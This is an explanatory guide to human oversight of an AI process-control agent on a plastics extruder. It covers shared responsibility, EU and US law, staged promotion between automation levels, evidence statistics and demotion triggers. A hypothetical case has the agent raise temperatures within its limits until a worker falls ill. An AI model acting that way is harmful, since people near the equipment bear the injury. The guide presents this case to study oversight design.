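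The agent prepared the setting, and the operator confirmed it after five seconds, using a screen 40 metres from the job card. The plant manager had put one operator in charge of three lines, assuming each review would take 45 seconds. When the prompt appeared, two other prompts were already open and an alarm was sounding.

The operator had the authority to refuse the adjustment, but not enough time to assess it and barely enough knowledge. Most of the blame therefore moves to the plant manager, who set the workload, and to the process engineer, whose limit mattered more once the operator's check had become so cursory. The data scientist had still not warned the shift, and the supplier had designed a prompt that named neither the material nor its limit.

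A record of an approval click shows only that someone clicked. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium discussion site, asks what a hospital could demonstrate six months after a clinician overrode an AI recommendation: what the clinician saw, which version of the model produced the recommendation, and whether intervention was possible. A plant should also record which other prompts and alarms were open at the time of the click, and keep the staff roster.

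#### Automatic level

The agent raised the temperature in five steps of 2 °C over 40 minutes, within its rate limit. No alarm sounded, because every step was inside the envelope and the pressure was improving. The operator was working on another line and learned of the problem when the worker fell ill.

For the second condition, the three hours count only from when the supervisor could have known. The operator had the authority to switch off the agent but no reason to do so, which left the process engineer's limit as the last barrier. The plant manager had let the agent run on a material that was new to it, the data scientist had known this and told one person, and the supplier's software did not prompt for the material in the machine. An investigator would want the approved limits with a name and date, the release form for the granulate, the distribution list of the validation report and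 the agent's log of changes.

| Level | Knowledge | Time | Authority | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggestion | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Confirmation | Barely | No | Yes | Partly |
| Automatic | No | No | Yes | No |

Authority is the only condition met at every level. It is also the easiest to provide, since a manager can grant it with one sentence in a manual. Different facts would change who is responsible. For example, an operator at the automatic level who smelled burning plastic and ignored it for an hour would bear considerable responsibility.

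The process engineer made the same mistake in all four versions. The mistake was a minor cause of the outcome when the operator chose the setting with care, and the main cause when the agent chose it alone. Raising the level of automation therefore increases the engineer's responsibility, even if the job description stays the same.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can be blamed despite having had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in a moral crumple zone the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

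Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. A maintenance crew had also left valves closed two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident.

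Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming it primarily on human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems but still concluded that the accident would have been a minor one "except for human failures". By the four conditions, the operators lacked knowledge because of how others had designed the control room.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, is harder to judge. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. Elish accepts that the crew had enough information to recover. But the stall warning stopped when the nose was far too high and came back whenever a pilot began to lower it. Airbus had started replacing that type of sensor but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

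She also points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be considered to have failed. A process-control agent could pass a similar acceptance test by handing over on time, even if the operator is busy with two other lines.

Operators don't always get the blame. When the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way to notice the error, and because months of inquiry had already placed the fault with the manufacturer before the public heard of it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also looked beyond the operators in its report on the Toledo fire.

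Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents and their press coverage, mainly in the United States. It shows that moral crumple zones occur but gives little indication of how often. She also leaves legal liability aside. Still, the confirmation level seems very likely to produce a moral crumple zone, because each prompt records the operator's name and the time, while the outdated limit that made the bad setting possible may have no name attached.

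### The case for one named person

There is still a reasonable argument for putting one person in charge. US aviation law makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and … the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft, so one person has the right to decide in an emergency without consulting others. When many people share responsibility, each can assume that another will act, and afterwards each can blame someone else. Someone who expects to answer for the outcome also has a reason to object before a badly prepared system goes live.

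The Toledo fire offers some support for making one person responsible. Managers decided in a meeting to keep the crude oil tower running, but one person with an explicit duty to stop it at a defined point might have shut it down.

Elish cites the aviation rule as an example of the problem, because courts kept holding pilots liable as control moved to the software. Her objection is strong where the named person has responsibility without control. But the rule grants both in one sentence, so a plant that assigns only the responsibility has not fully adopted the rule.

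Naming the operator as responsible works well at the prediction level, because the operator chooses the setting and so isn't blamed for the agent's decision. It mostly works at the suggestion level too, provided the records include the full list of suggestions. At the confirmation level, it is fair only if the plant protects the time for a proper review. At the automatic level, two people have to be named. The operator on shift should have the final say on stopping the agent, since nobody else is close enough. The process engineer should answer for the settings the agent may choose, because the engineer has had weeks to think about the limits.

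Splitting responsibility like this can leave some effects unassigned. In the granulate case, nobody was responsible for the effect of a new material on the agent. The plant manager therefore has to answer for anything the plant has not assigned to someone else.

The plant can also schedule reviews for moments when people can make good use of them. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, warn that the chain between a decision and a responsible human grows longer as agents act more independently. They distinguish a checkpoint, which always stops the work at a fixed step, from an escalation, which happens only when the agent judges that it needs help. A checkpoint is easier to audit because everyone knows in advance where it is. Their paper is conceptual and draws its examples from public administration, but the idea also applies to process control. On the extruder, a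 compulsory review at every change of material would have caught the error and taken far less of the operator's attention than twelve prompts an hour.

### European Union law

Three EU laws matter most, and much of what they contain has not yet taken effect.

| Law | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 (staff knowledge of AI) | Applies |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for high-risk uses listed in Annex III | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
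| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for high-risk AI in products such as pressure equipment | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027, with further AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the AI Act's dates and several of its definitions in July. Guides written before then are likely to be wrong about both.

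The Act calls the company that develops an AI system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. A plant that builds its own agent is both. (Confusingly, "operator" in the Act means any of the companies involved, never the person at the machine.)

#### When a control agent is high-risk

Articles 14 and 26 cover only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways to qualify. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must be assessed by an outside body. A system is also normally high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III. That list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not plastics factories or refineries.

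How the European Union's rules apply to a control agent depends almost entirely on whether it is a "safety component". The new definition covers any component that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

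The extruder agent exists to improve quality, so only the exception could cover it. The exception may well apply if the agent can overheat plastic enough to make somebody ill and nothing else would prevent that. It is much less likely to apply if the machine has an independent cut-out at 192 °C. Even a safety component is high-risk under the product route only if the machine needs an outside assessment, and most machinery doesn't. The agent in the example is therefore probably not high-risk, even though it hurt someone.

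The European Commission reasons similarly in its draft examples for energy networks. Software that forecasts electricity demand has no direct safety function, because other systems handle safety. A program that warns a grid control centre of coming outages is not high-risk, partly because it does not act and only gives the staff more options. That reason would not apply to an agent that switched the loads itself, so moving to the automatic level can affect an agent's legal class.

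These examples offer little protection. The draft dates from May, before the new definition became law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) also states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Annex III also lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. If a plant used AI to analyze operator logs and score operators by how fast they confirm settings, that AI system would probably be high-risk, regardless of what the control agent does.

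#### Oversight duties

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

*Article 26* of the same edition sets out the plant's duties as deployer. The plant must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell workers and their representatives before it uses the system at their workplace. If it has reason to think that normal use creates a serious risk, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authorities.

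Together, the two articles cover knowledge, authority and training, but neither mentions time. A plant could therefore comply with the wording and still leave one person with more lines than anyone can watch, although a lawyer could argue that oversight is not "effective" if it always comes too late.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers further units of the same type and model, so a supplier could keep selling an unchanged agent for years. Switching an agent from confirmation to automatic mode might end the exemption if the supplier never designed it for that change.

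For agents that are not high-risk, Article 4 already requires suppliers and plants to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The July amendment clarified that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

#### Machinery

An extruder is a machine, so its manufacturer must also follow the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. Control systems whose behaviour evolves through learning must not take the machine beyond its defined task, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. Software that performs safety functions must record data on its safety-related decisions, and those data must remain available for a year. If a plant modifies a machine so heavily that the change creates a new hazard and requires new protective measures, the plant can become responsible for the manufacturer's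 duties.

The July amendment moved machinery into a part of the AI Act's annex where Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly. The Commission has to write matching requirements into the machinery rules instead. The European Union lists what these must reflect: the section of the AI Act that contains Article 14, and four further articles. Article 26 is not among them. As things stand, a maker of high-risk machinery will have to design for human oversight, while the factory that runs the machine won't have the AI Act's duty to staff it. General law on workplace safety has to fill the gap. (A safety component in a water network is still subject to both articles, because it is high-risk through Annex III.)

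#### Product liability

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. If a defendant fails to disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective.

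In the granulate case, the worker could claim against the software supplier but would have to persuade a court that a screen without material limits is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The plant could not use the directive to recover the cost of the brittle strip, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. Whether the plant can recover that cost depends on its contract with the supplier.

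A company also counts as a manufacturer if it develops a product for its own use or substantially modifies one outside the original manufacturer's control. A plant that retrains a purchased agent on its own data should therefore ask its lawyers whether the retraining makes it the manufacturer.

The directive is also a reason to keep logs longer than the AI Act requires. An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation lasts ten years, or up to 25 if the injury is slow to appear. A plant that deletes its logs after six months may lose the only proof of what the operator saw.

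### Guidance and law outside the EU

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and networks that control physical equipment. The agencies leave responsibility for functional safety with humans and advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. They want plants to define roles before installing AI, keep people involved in important decisions, and make sure the process can continue safely if the AI fails. The guidance is voluntary, and although it helps plants decide who should have which task, it can't settle who is liable.

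Binding rules for the most dangerous US plants are older and don't mention AI. The Process Safety Management standard of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, covers sites with large quantities of hazardous chemicals, such as refineries. An extruder hall would normally fall outside it. The standard puts the duties on the employer:

- Written procedures have to state the safe operating limits, the consequences of leaving them and the steps to get back.
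- Before changing the technology, equipment or procedures, the employer has to document the technical reason, the effect on safety and who has to authorise the change.
- Operators need training in the change before the process starts up with it.
- After an incident that caused or could have caused a catastrophic release, an investigation has to begin within 48 hours. The employer keeps the report for five years.

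Under the 1992 rule, an adjustment within approved limits is ordinary operation, but installing an agent that makes such adjustments is, on any sensible reading, a change of technology. The employer would therefore have to record the reasons and authorisation that were missing in the granulate case. This makes the rule more useful here than the AI Act, which would probably not class the agent as high-risk.

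### A responsibility table for a plant

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a pattern for assigning responsibility in advance. The code, which is for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, separates four roles: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the owner, and providing independent assurance. It also requires these companies to give the people in each role enough staff, money, information and computing power. A plant has to do the same, since the four conditions apply to process engineers as much as to operators. An engineer who gets one hour a month to review the limits of thirty agents would also take the blame for failures they had little chance to prevent.

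Each row in the table below has one owner, and the plant should enter that person's name beside the job title. The plant manager oversees every row and answers for anything the table doesn't cover. At a small plant, one person may appear in several rows, but nobody should check their own work. The operator on shift always owns the off switch and needs no permission to use it. Switching the agent back on is a separate decision, which the operator shouldn't make alone because they may be tired and under pressure to restore production.

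| Matter | Owner | Support and monitoring | Independent check | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of the operating envelope | Process engineer | Data scientist reports where the model lacks data | Safety engineer | Signed limits for each material, with date and reason |
| New materials and products | Production manager | Purchasing sends the data sheet to the process engineer and data scientist | Safety engineer | Release form stating whether the agent may run |
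| Approval of a proposed setting | Operator on shift | Process engineer reviews wrong settings that got through | Shift leader, by sampling | What the screen displayed, the answer, the times and other open alarms |
| Settings made at the automatic level | Process engineer | Operator on shift supervises | Safety engineer | Log of changes, with the version of the limits in force |
| Model upkeep | Data scientist | Supplier reports known faults and updates | Process engineer replays recorded faults | Model version, training data and test results |
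| Logs | Control-system engineer | Data scientist reports gaps | Staff representative checks who has read them | Retention dates and list of readers |
| Switching the agent off | Operator on shift | Shift leader provides help | Trainer tests it in drills | Time, and the reason once the process is stable |
| Switching the agent on again | Process engineer | Operator on shift confirms the state of the line | Safety engineer, after any injury or trip | Cause of the stop and what has changed since |
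| Staffing and time to respond | Production manager | Trainer supplies measured takeover times | Safety engineer | Roster and simulator results |

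## Moving an agent up or down a level

The process engineer responsible for settings at the automatic level needs good evidence before agreeing to move an agent there. Most of that evidence has to come from running the same agent at lower levels on the same line. An agent usually starts with shadow running, then moves to the suggestion level, the confirmation level and finally the automatic level in a narrow operating envelope, which engineers widen later. Operators can ask the agent for predictions during shadow running because doing so changes nothing on the machine.

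### Where to start

An agent can move up a level first on the less sensitive and better-instrumented parts of a line. Heider and colleagues argue that where mistakes do little damage, the agent can choose from a wider range of acceptable settings and faces less scrutiny. When a machine has only just received sensors, engineers may not yet know how much its readings normally vary, for instance between summer and winter.

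A plant should still check what lies downstream, because the agent's adjustments to a harmless-looking machine will also disturb any sensitive machine it feeds.

### The stages and their gates

Each move up a level has a gate where the plant checks the agent, the operators and its own organisation. The plant should set the criteria for passing before a stage begins, so that people who want the agent promoted can't adjust them to fit the results.

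| Gate | The agent | The operators | The organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running to suggestion | Predictions stay within the agreed error, and no proposal leaves the envelope | They can read the screen and know they may ignore it | An engineer reviews the disagreements, and each material has an owner for its limits |
| Suggestion to confirmation | Settings that operators applied gave the predicted pressure | They reject wrong suggestions planted on a simulator | The staffing plan leaves time for careful reviews |
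| Confirmation to automatic | A clean run is long enough for the target failure rate, and the fallback works on the real line | Every shift has passed a takeover drill | Purchasing reports new materials to the agent's owners, and the named people have signed |
| Wider envelope | The present envelope has a clean record, and simulations cover the new region | They have practised a fault from the new region | Engineers have reviewed all overrides and incidents |

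*Development of an Assessment Methodology* (Kovesdi, Spielman and colleagues, 2021) matches the assessment effort to the risk and complexity of the change. When both are low, past operating experience, operators' preferences and expert judgement are enough. A high-risk change of medium or high complexity calls for an analysis of every use case. The paper recommends involving human-factors specialists, operations and training staff, control engineers and the supplier. This is a sensible way to avoid extensive paperwork for a small increase in automation, but the method was written for nuclear control rooms, and a plastics plant would have to simplify it.

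#### Shadow running

In shadow running, the agent receives live data and the plant records its proposals without applying them. The agent should already have passed tests away from the live plant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts shadow running fourth, after tests on held-out data, simulator stress tests and a replay on a digital copy of the plant. CISA and its partner agencies also advise plants to test on separate equipment before moving to production.

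Shadow running reveals late answers, missing data and proposals outside the envelope. Engineers also use it to test the predictive model by entering the settings the operator actually used and comparing the predicted pressure with the measured pressure.

Running an agent as an advisor can't show what its own settings would have done. Suppose the pressure is low and the agent proposes raising heating zone 3 by 4 °C, but the operator speeds up the screw instead. The pressure recovers, but nobody learns whether the warmer zone would have worked. The agent's next proposal then starts from the state the operator created, so its mistakes never accumulate. The "advisor mode" in *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) has the same limitation. It compares a controller's advice with recorded production batches one step at a time, and any improvement it finds is a prediction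 by the controller's model.

How often the agent and operator agree is a poor measure of the agent's performance, because many combinations of the eight parameters give an acceptable pressure. An engineer has to review the disagreements and decide which ones matter.

#### Suggestion level with recorded outcomes

At this advisory stage, some of the agent's settings reach the machine. For each suggestion, the log should record the whole list, the operator's choice, the values entered and the pressure that followed. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (2026), a plan for security software in industrial plants, includes a similar stage. Even if the plant never automates anything, the recommendations that operators accept or reject show whether they understand the agent's advice and whether it fits normal practice.

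The outcomes cover only suggestions that operators chose to follow, so the riskiest ones usually remain untested. Comparing a week with the agent to a week without it is also difficult. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a real factory trial in which researchers controlled the production mode and heat demand, but the runs still began from different states. Alternating every few hours between running with and without the agent would help, as long as the process settles in between.

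#### Confirmation level

At this stage the agent writes values to the machine for the first time, so plant staff can test the connection, range checks, watchdog and fallback while an operator still approves each change.

According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the distillation column in Yokkaichi skipped this stage and went straight from the suggestion level to direct control. Skipping it is understandable on a column that needs frequent valve adjustments, but a plant then tests the write connection and unsupervised decisions at the same time.

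#### Automatic level in a narrow envelope

The first automatic envelope might allow zone 3 to move only between 185 and 191 °C, on day shifts, with one product. Engineers should widen one limit at a time, so a new problem has one likely cause. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the reasoning behind this, which researchers call "confidence bootstrapping". A restricted deployment limits early risk while safe operation builds up evidence.

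*BALLAST* (2026) proposes numerical requirements for software that keeps changing a plant's configuration to frustrate attackers. When the software moves to a different kind of facility, it only observes for the first 14 days, and its error must stay below a threshold for seven consecutive days. For the next 14 days, it makes changes at half the normal frequency with twice the safety margin. It must complete 5,000 changes without a violation, and any violation returns the plant to a fixed configuration. Even at the fastest permitted pace of one change every four minutes, 14 days allow only 5,040 changes, so this stage would probably take longer than planned.

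Operators also need to know that they are allowed to stop the agent. During the 35-day run in Yokkaichi, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop it. The colleague thought they were nervous because the AI moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They may also have been unsure of their authority, which a plant should make clear before the first automatic shift.

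### How many clean decisions are enough

Suppose the agent makes twelve decisions an hour and an engineer later judges whether each was safe. If a fraction ε of its decisions is unsafe, the chance of seeing none in N decisions is (1 − ε)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of ε at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − ε)^N = 0.05, which gives ε ≈ 3/N for large N

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the formula to software agents and finds that an agent with ten clean approvals could still have a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

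If an agent makes no unsafe decisions in a test of 300 decisions, the upper bound on its unsafe-decision rate is about 1%. At twelve decisions an hour, the test takes only 25 hours, and a 1% rate would mean one unsafe decision about every eight hours. An agent that averages one unsafe decision every 24 hours would pass this test about 35% of the time.

Suppose the plant wants at most one unsafe decision per 1,000 hours, or one in 12,000 decisions. To demonstrate this, the agent has to make about 36,000 decisions in a row without an unsafe one, which takes 3,000 hours, or 125 days of round-the-clock production. A line that runs eight hours a day needs 375 days. In general, the run without unsafe decisions has to last three times as long as the interval between them that the plant wants to demonstrate. Yokogawa reports that the 35 days in Yokkaichi came to 840 hours. A run of that length without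 takeovers shows only that takeovers happen less than about once in 280 hours.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run would occur at most 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the assessor believed before the test.

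A good agent can also fail. An agent that makes an unsafe decision every 10,000 hours on average, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26% chance of making at least one in 3,000 hours. If it makes exactly one, the plant needs about 57,000 decisions in total, or 198 days, to support the same claim. If engineers correct the fault, the count starts again because the corrected agent is a new version.

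Other safeguards can shorten the test. If independent equipment reliably stops nine out of ten unsafe decisions, the agent itself only has to make no more than one per 100 hours, which takes 12.5 days to demonstrate. This works only if the equipment doesn't fail in the same situations as the agent.

#### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that decisions are independent and that conditions stay the same. Neither is quite true in a factory.

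Suppose the agent's errors depend on the batch of granulate, and the line used 20 batches in the 125 days. The 36,000 decisions then count as only 20 tests, and the upper bound on the share of batches that cause errors is 14%, or about one in seven. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that when tests are dependent, a system that has run without failure sometimes deserves less confidence than one with a few failures. They also find that assuming independence is sometimes safe, so a plant has to examine its own data for clusters of errors.

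New materials, worn screws and replaced sensors all change the conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much evidence from an old setting counts in a new one for self-driving vehicles. In its example, 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting replace about 120 in the new one. That ratio depends partly on difficult situations being rarer in the new setting, which nobody can assume when a plant switches to a cheaper granulate.

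The model's version also matters, because the 35 clean days were recorded with the version that ran in January and February. Yokogawa's customer story says a new version of the model started work in Yokkaichi in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, but its 2023 announcement says the same model stayed in use after a shutdown. These accounts conflict unless they refer to different shutdowns.

Widening the envelope causes the same problem. If only 5% of decisions fall in the newly permitted region, the agent would take almost seven years to make 36,000 decisions there. Engineers therefore have to justify the wider limits mainly from knowledge of the material, simulations and independent protection.

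### Why a high approval rate proves little

A high approval rate is weak evidence that an agent should be promoted, because the rate barely changes with the agent's reliability. The operator in the earlier example rejects 60% of wrong proposals and 5% of right ones. This operator would approve 93.9% of proposals from an agent that is wrong 2% of the time, and 94.9% from an agent that is wrong 0.1% of the time. The first agent is wrong twenty times as often, but the approval rates differ by only one percentage point, which is probably less than the difference between two operators.

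Approvals can also be mistakes. *Adaptive automation*, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes an experiment in which students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with help from software. When the software gave wrong advice, the students followed it about half the time.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that a clean run while operators review the agent's settings bounds the failure rate with review, but the plant needs to know the rate without it. If operators stopped forty bad settings, the agent's record would be clean only because they stepped in. The plant should therefore count every unsafe proposal, including the rejected ones. For a sample of cases, it can also hide the agent's setting until the operator has chosen one, and have an engineer compare the two.

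### Moving down

A plant also has to be able to move an agent down, to a level that depends on what went wrong. CISA advises plants to define thresholds at which they return to non-AI control, and warns that problems with AI in active control can escalate before operators notice.

| Trigger | Sign | Move to | Return when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | The reading departs from a second sensor or a manual measurement | Fallback controller, agent off | The sensor is calibrated and predictions fit again |
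| New material | The release form names a material the agent hasn't processed | Shadow running | The agent has passed the gates for this material |
| Start-up | The line is not in steady production | Operator's control, with the standard recipe | Readings have been steady for an agreed time |
| Model update | The version number changes | Shadow running | The new version passes a replay of recorded faults and a fresh shadow run |
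| Rising overrides | Operators reverse the agent's settings more often than usual | Confirmation level | An engineer has found the cause |
| Failed takeover drill | An operator can't take over in the available time | Confirmation level on that shift, with a second person in reach | The operator passes the drill |

With a drifting sensor, moving from automatic to suggestion would not be enough, because the operator would then receive plausible but wrong advice.

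An operator who fails a drill can't yet run the line alone, even though nothing is wrong with the agent. Switching the agent off would leave that operator in sole control. At the confirmation level, the operator can practise while the agent still finds the settings.

Some triggers need a numerical threshold. *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal-Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (2026) uses the rolling prediction error and runs of consecutive warnings to judge whether a model of heat and fluid flow is no longer accurate. A threshold can also be set for operator overrides. If operators average two per shift, six or more will occur by chance in about one shift in 60, or once every 20 days on a line with three shifts a day. Requiring six or more in each of two consecutive shifts removes nearly all these false alarms but delays the response by a shift.

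Moving an agent down a level also takes up the operator's time. If three extruders use the same version of an agent, a fault in it can send all three to the confirmation level. If each extruder's agent then makes twelve proposals an hour and each review takes 45 seconds, the operator spends 27 minutes of every hour reviewing. The plant needs a plan for this, such as calling in a colleague or returning two of the lines to fixed recipes.

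### Who should change the level during a shift

Some systems change their level of automation while the operator is working, either on the operator's command or automatically when the operator seems overloaded. The term *adaptive automation* covers both. Operators who make the change themselves aren't surprised by it, but they have to make it when they are busiest. When the system makes the change, operators have no extra task, but the change can distract or confuse them.

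In one experiment, students supervising several simulated unmanned vehicles performed better and felt more confident when they chose the level of automation than when the system adjusted it to their performance, but their workload was also higher. In another, where students steered a simulated robot arm, a combination of both methods worked best overall, but the students preferred their own commands to the system's changes, which occasionally confused them.

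The best evidence for changing levels automatically comes from a tracking task. Software measured students' brain activity and helped when their workload rose. A comparison group received the same help on the same schedule, regardless of their own workload, and did worse, so the timing of the help mattered. But in a study of simulated ground vehicles, switching levels harmed performance when people were already very busy, which is when a system that responds to workload would switch.

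Nearly all this research used students and simplified tasks. The nuclear systems in the review let operators choose the level. For example, General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor offers manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation for routine work, but its control system returns to manual automatically after a reactor or turbine trip. Letting operators choose the level does not guarantee that they will recover well from faults. Participants in Idaho who could choose what to automate were still slow to recover.

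A cautious rule for a process-control agent is to let software lower the level for technical reasons, such as a failed sensor, and leave other changes to the operator. Software should never raise the level beyond one that has passed its gate on that line. Otherwise, software that raises the level when the operator is busy would let an unproven agent act alone when nobody has time to watch it.

Any automatic trigger also needs protection against rapid switching. If the level rises when a workload score passes 70 and falls when it drops below 70, a score hovering around 70 will change the operator's job every few minutes. A deadband helps, as it does with alarms. For example, the level could rise at 80 and fall at 60, and each change could last at least 20 minutes. These figures are only illustrative, because the review found no research on how long a level should last.

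### Knowing which level is active

An operator who is wrong about the active level may wait for the agent while the agent waits for the operator. The review draws on a 2015 study of aircraft flight management systems by Silva and Hansman, who describe three ways this happens. On the extruder, they might look like this:

- **The level changes and the operator doesn't notice.** The agent drops from automatic to confirmation after a sensor warning. Its prompt stays unanswered while the pressure drifts.
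- **The operator expects a change that doesn't happen.** The operator presses "automatic", but the software refuses because the material isn't approved. The operator walks away.
- **The level changes to a different one from the one the operator expects.** The operator selects confirmation, but the software goes to suggestion, where someone has to enter the values by hand.

Silva and Hansman recommend a conspicuous display for the first case, training and cross-checks for the second, and a combination for the third. A cross-check can be as simple as reading the active level aloud at each shift change and comparing it with the screen.

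The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design guidelines make similar recommendations. Designers should fix the roles at each level in advance and give the operator controls for changing the level. If the system is about to change the level itself, it should warn the operator early enough to prevent the change. The screen should then give the reason and confirm that the change has taken place. A failed sensor may leave no time for a warning, which makes the reason and confirmation even more important.

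A display that reads "Agent prepares, you confirm" is better than one that reads "Level 3", because operators have to remember what a level number means. The message should appear beside the settings it applies to, since one operator may supervise machines at different levels when the easier machines are promoted first. If an operator has four extruders and only one is ready for the automatic level, it may be worth keeping that one at the confirmation level until a second is ready, particularly if the expected saving is small.
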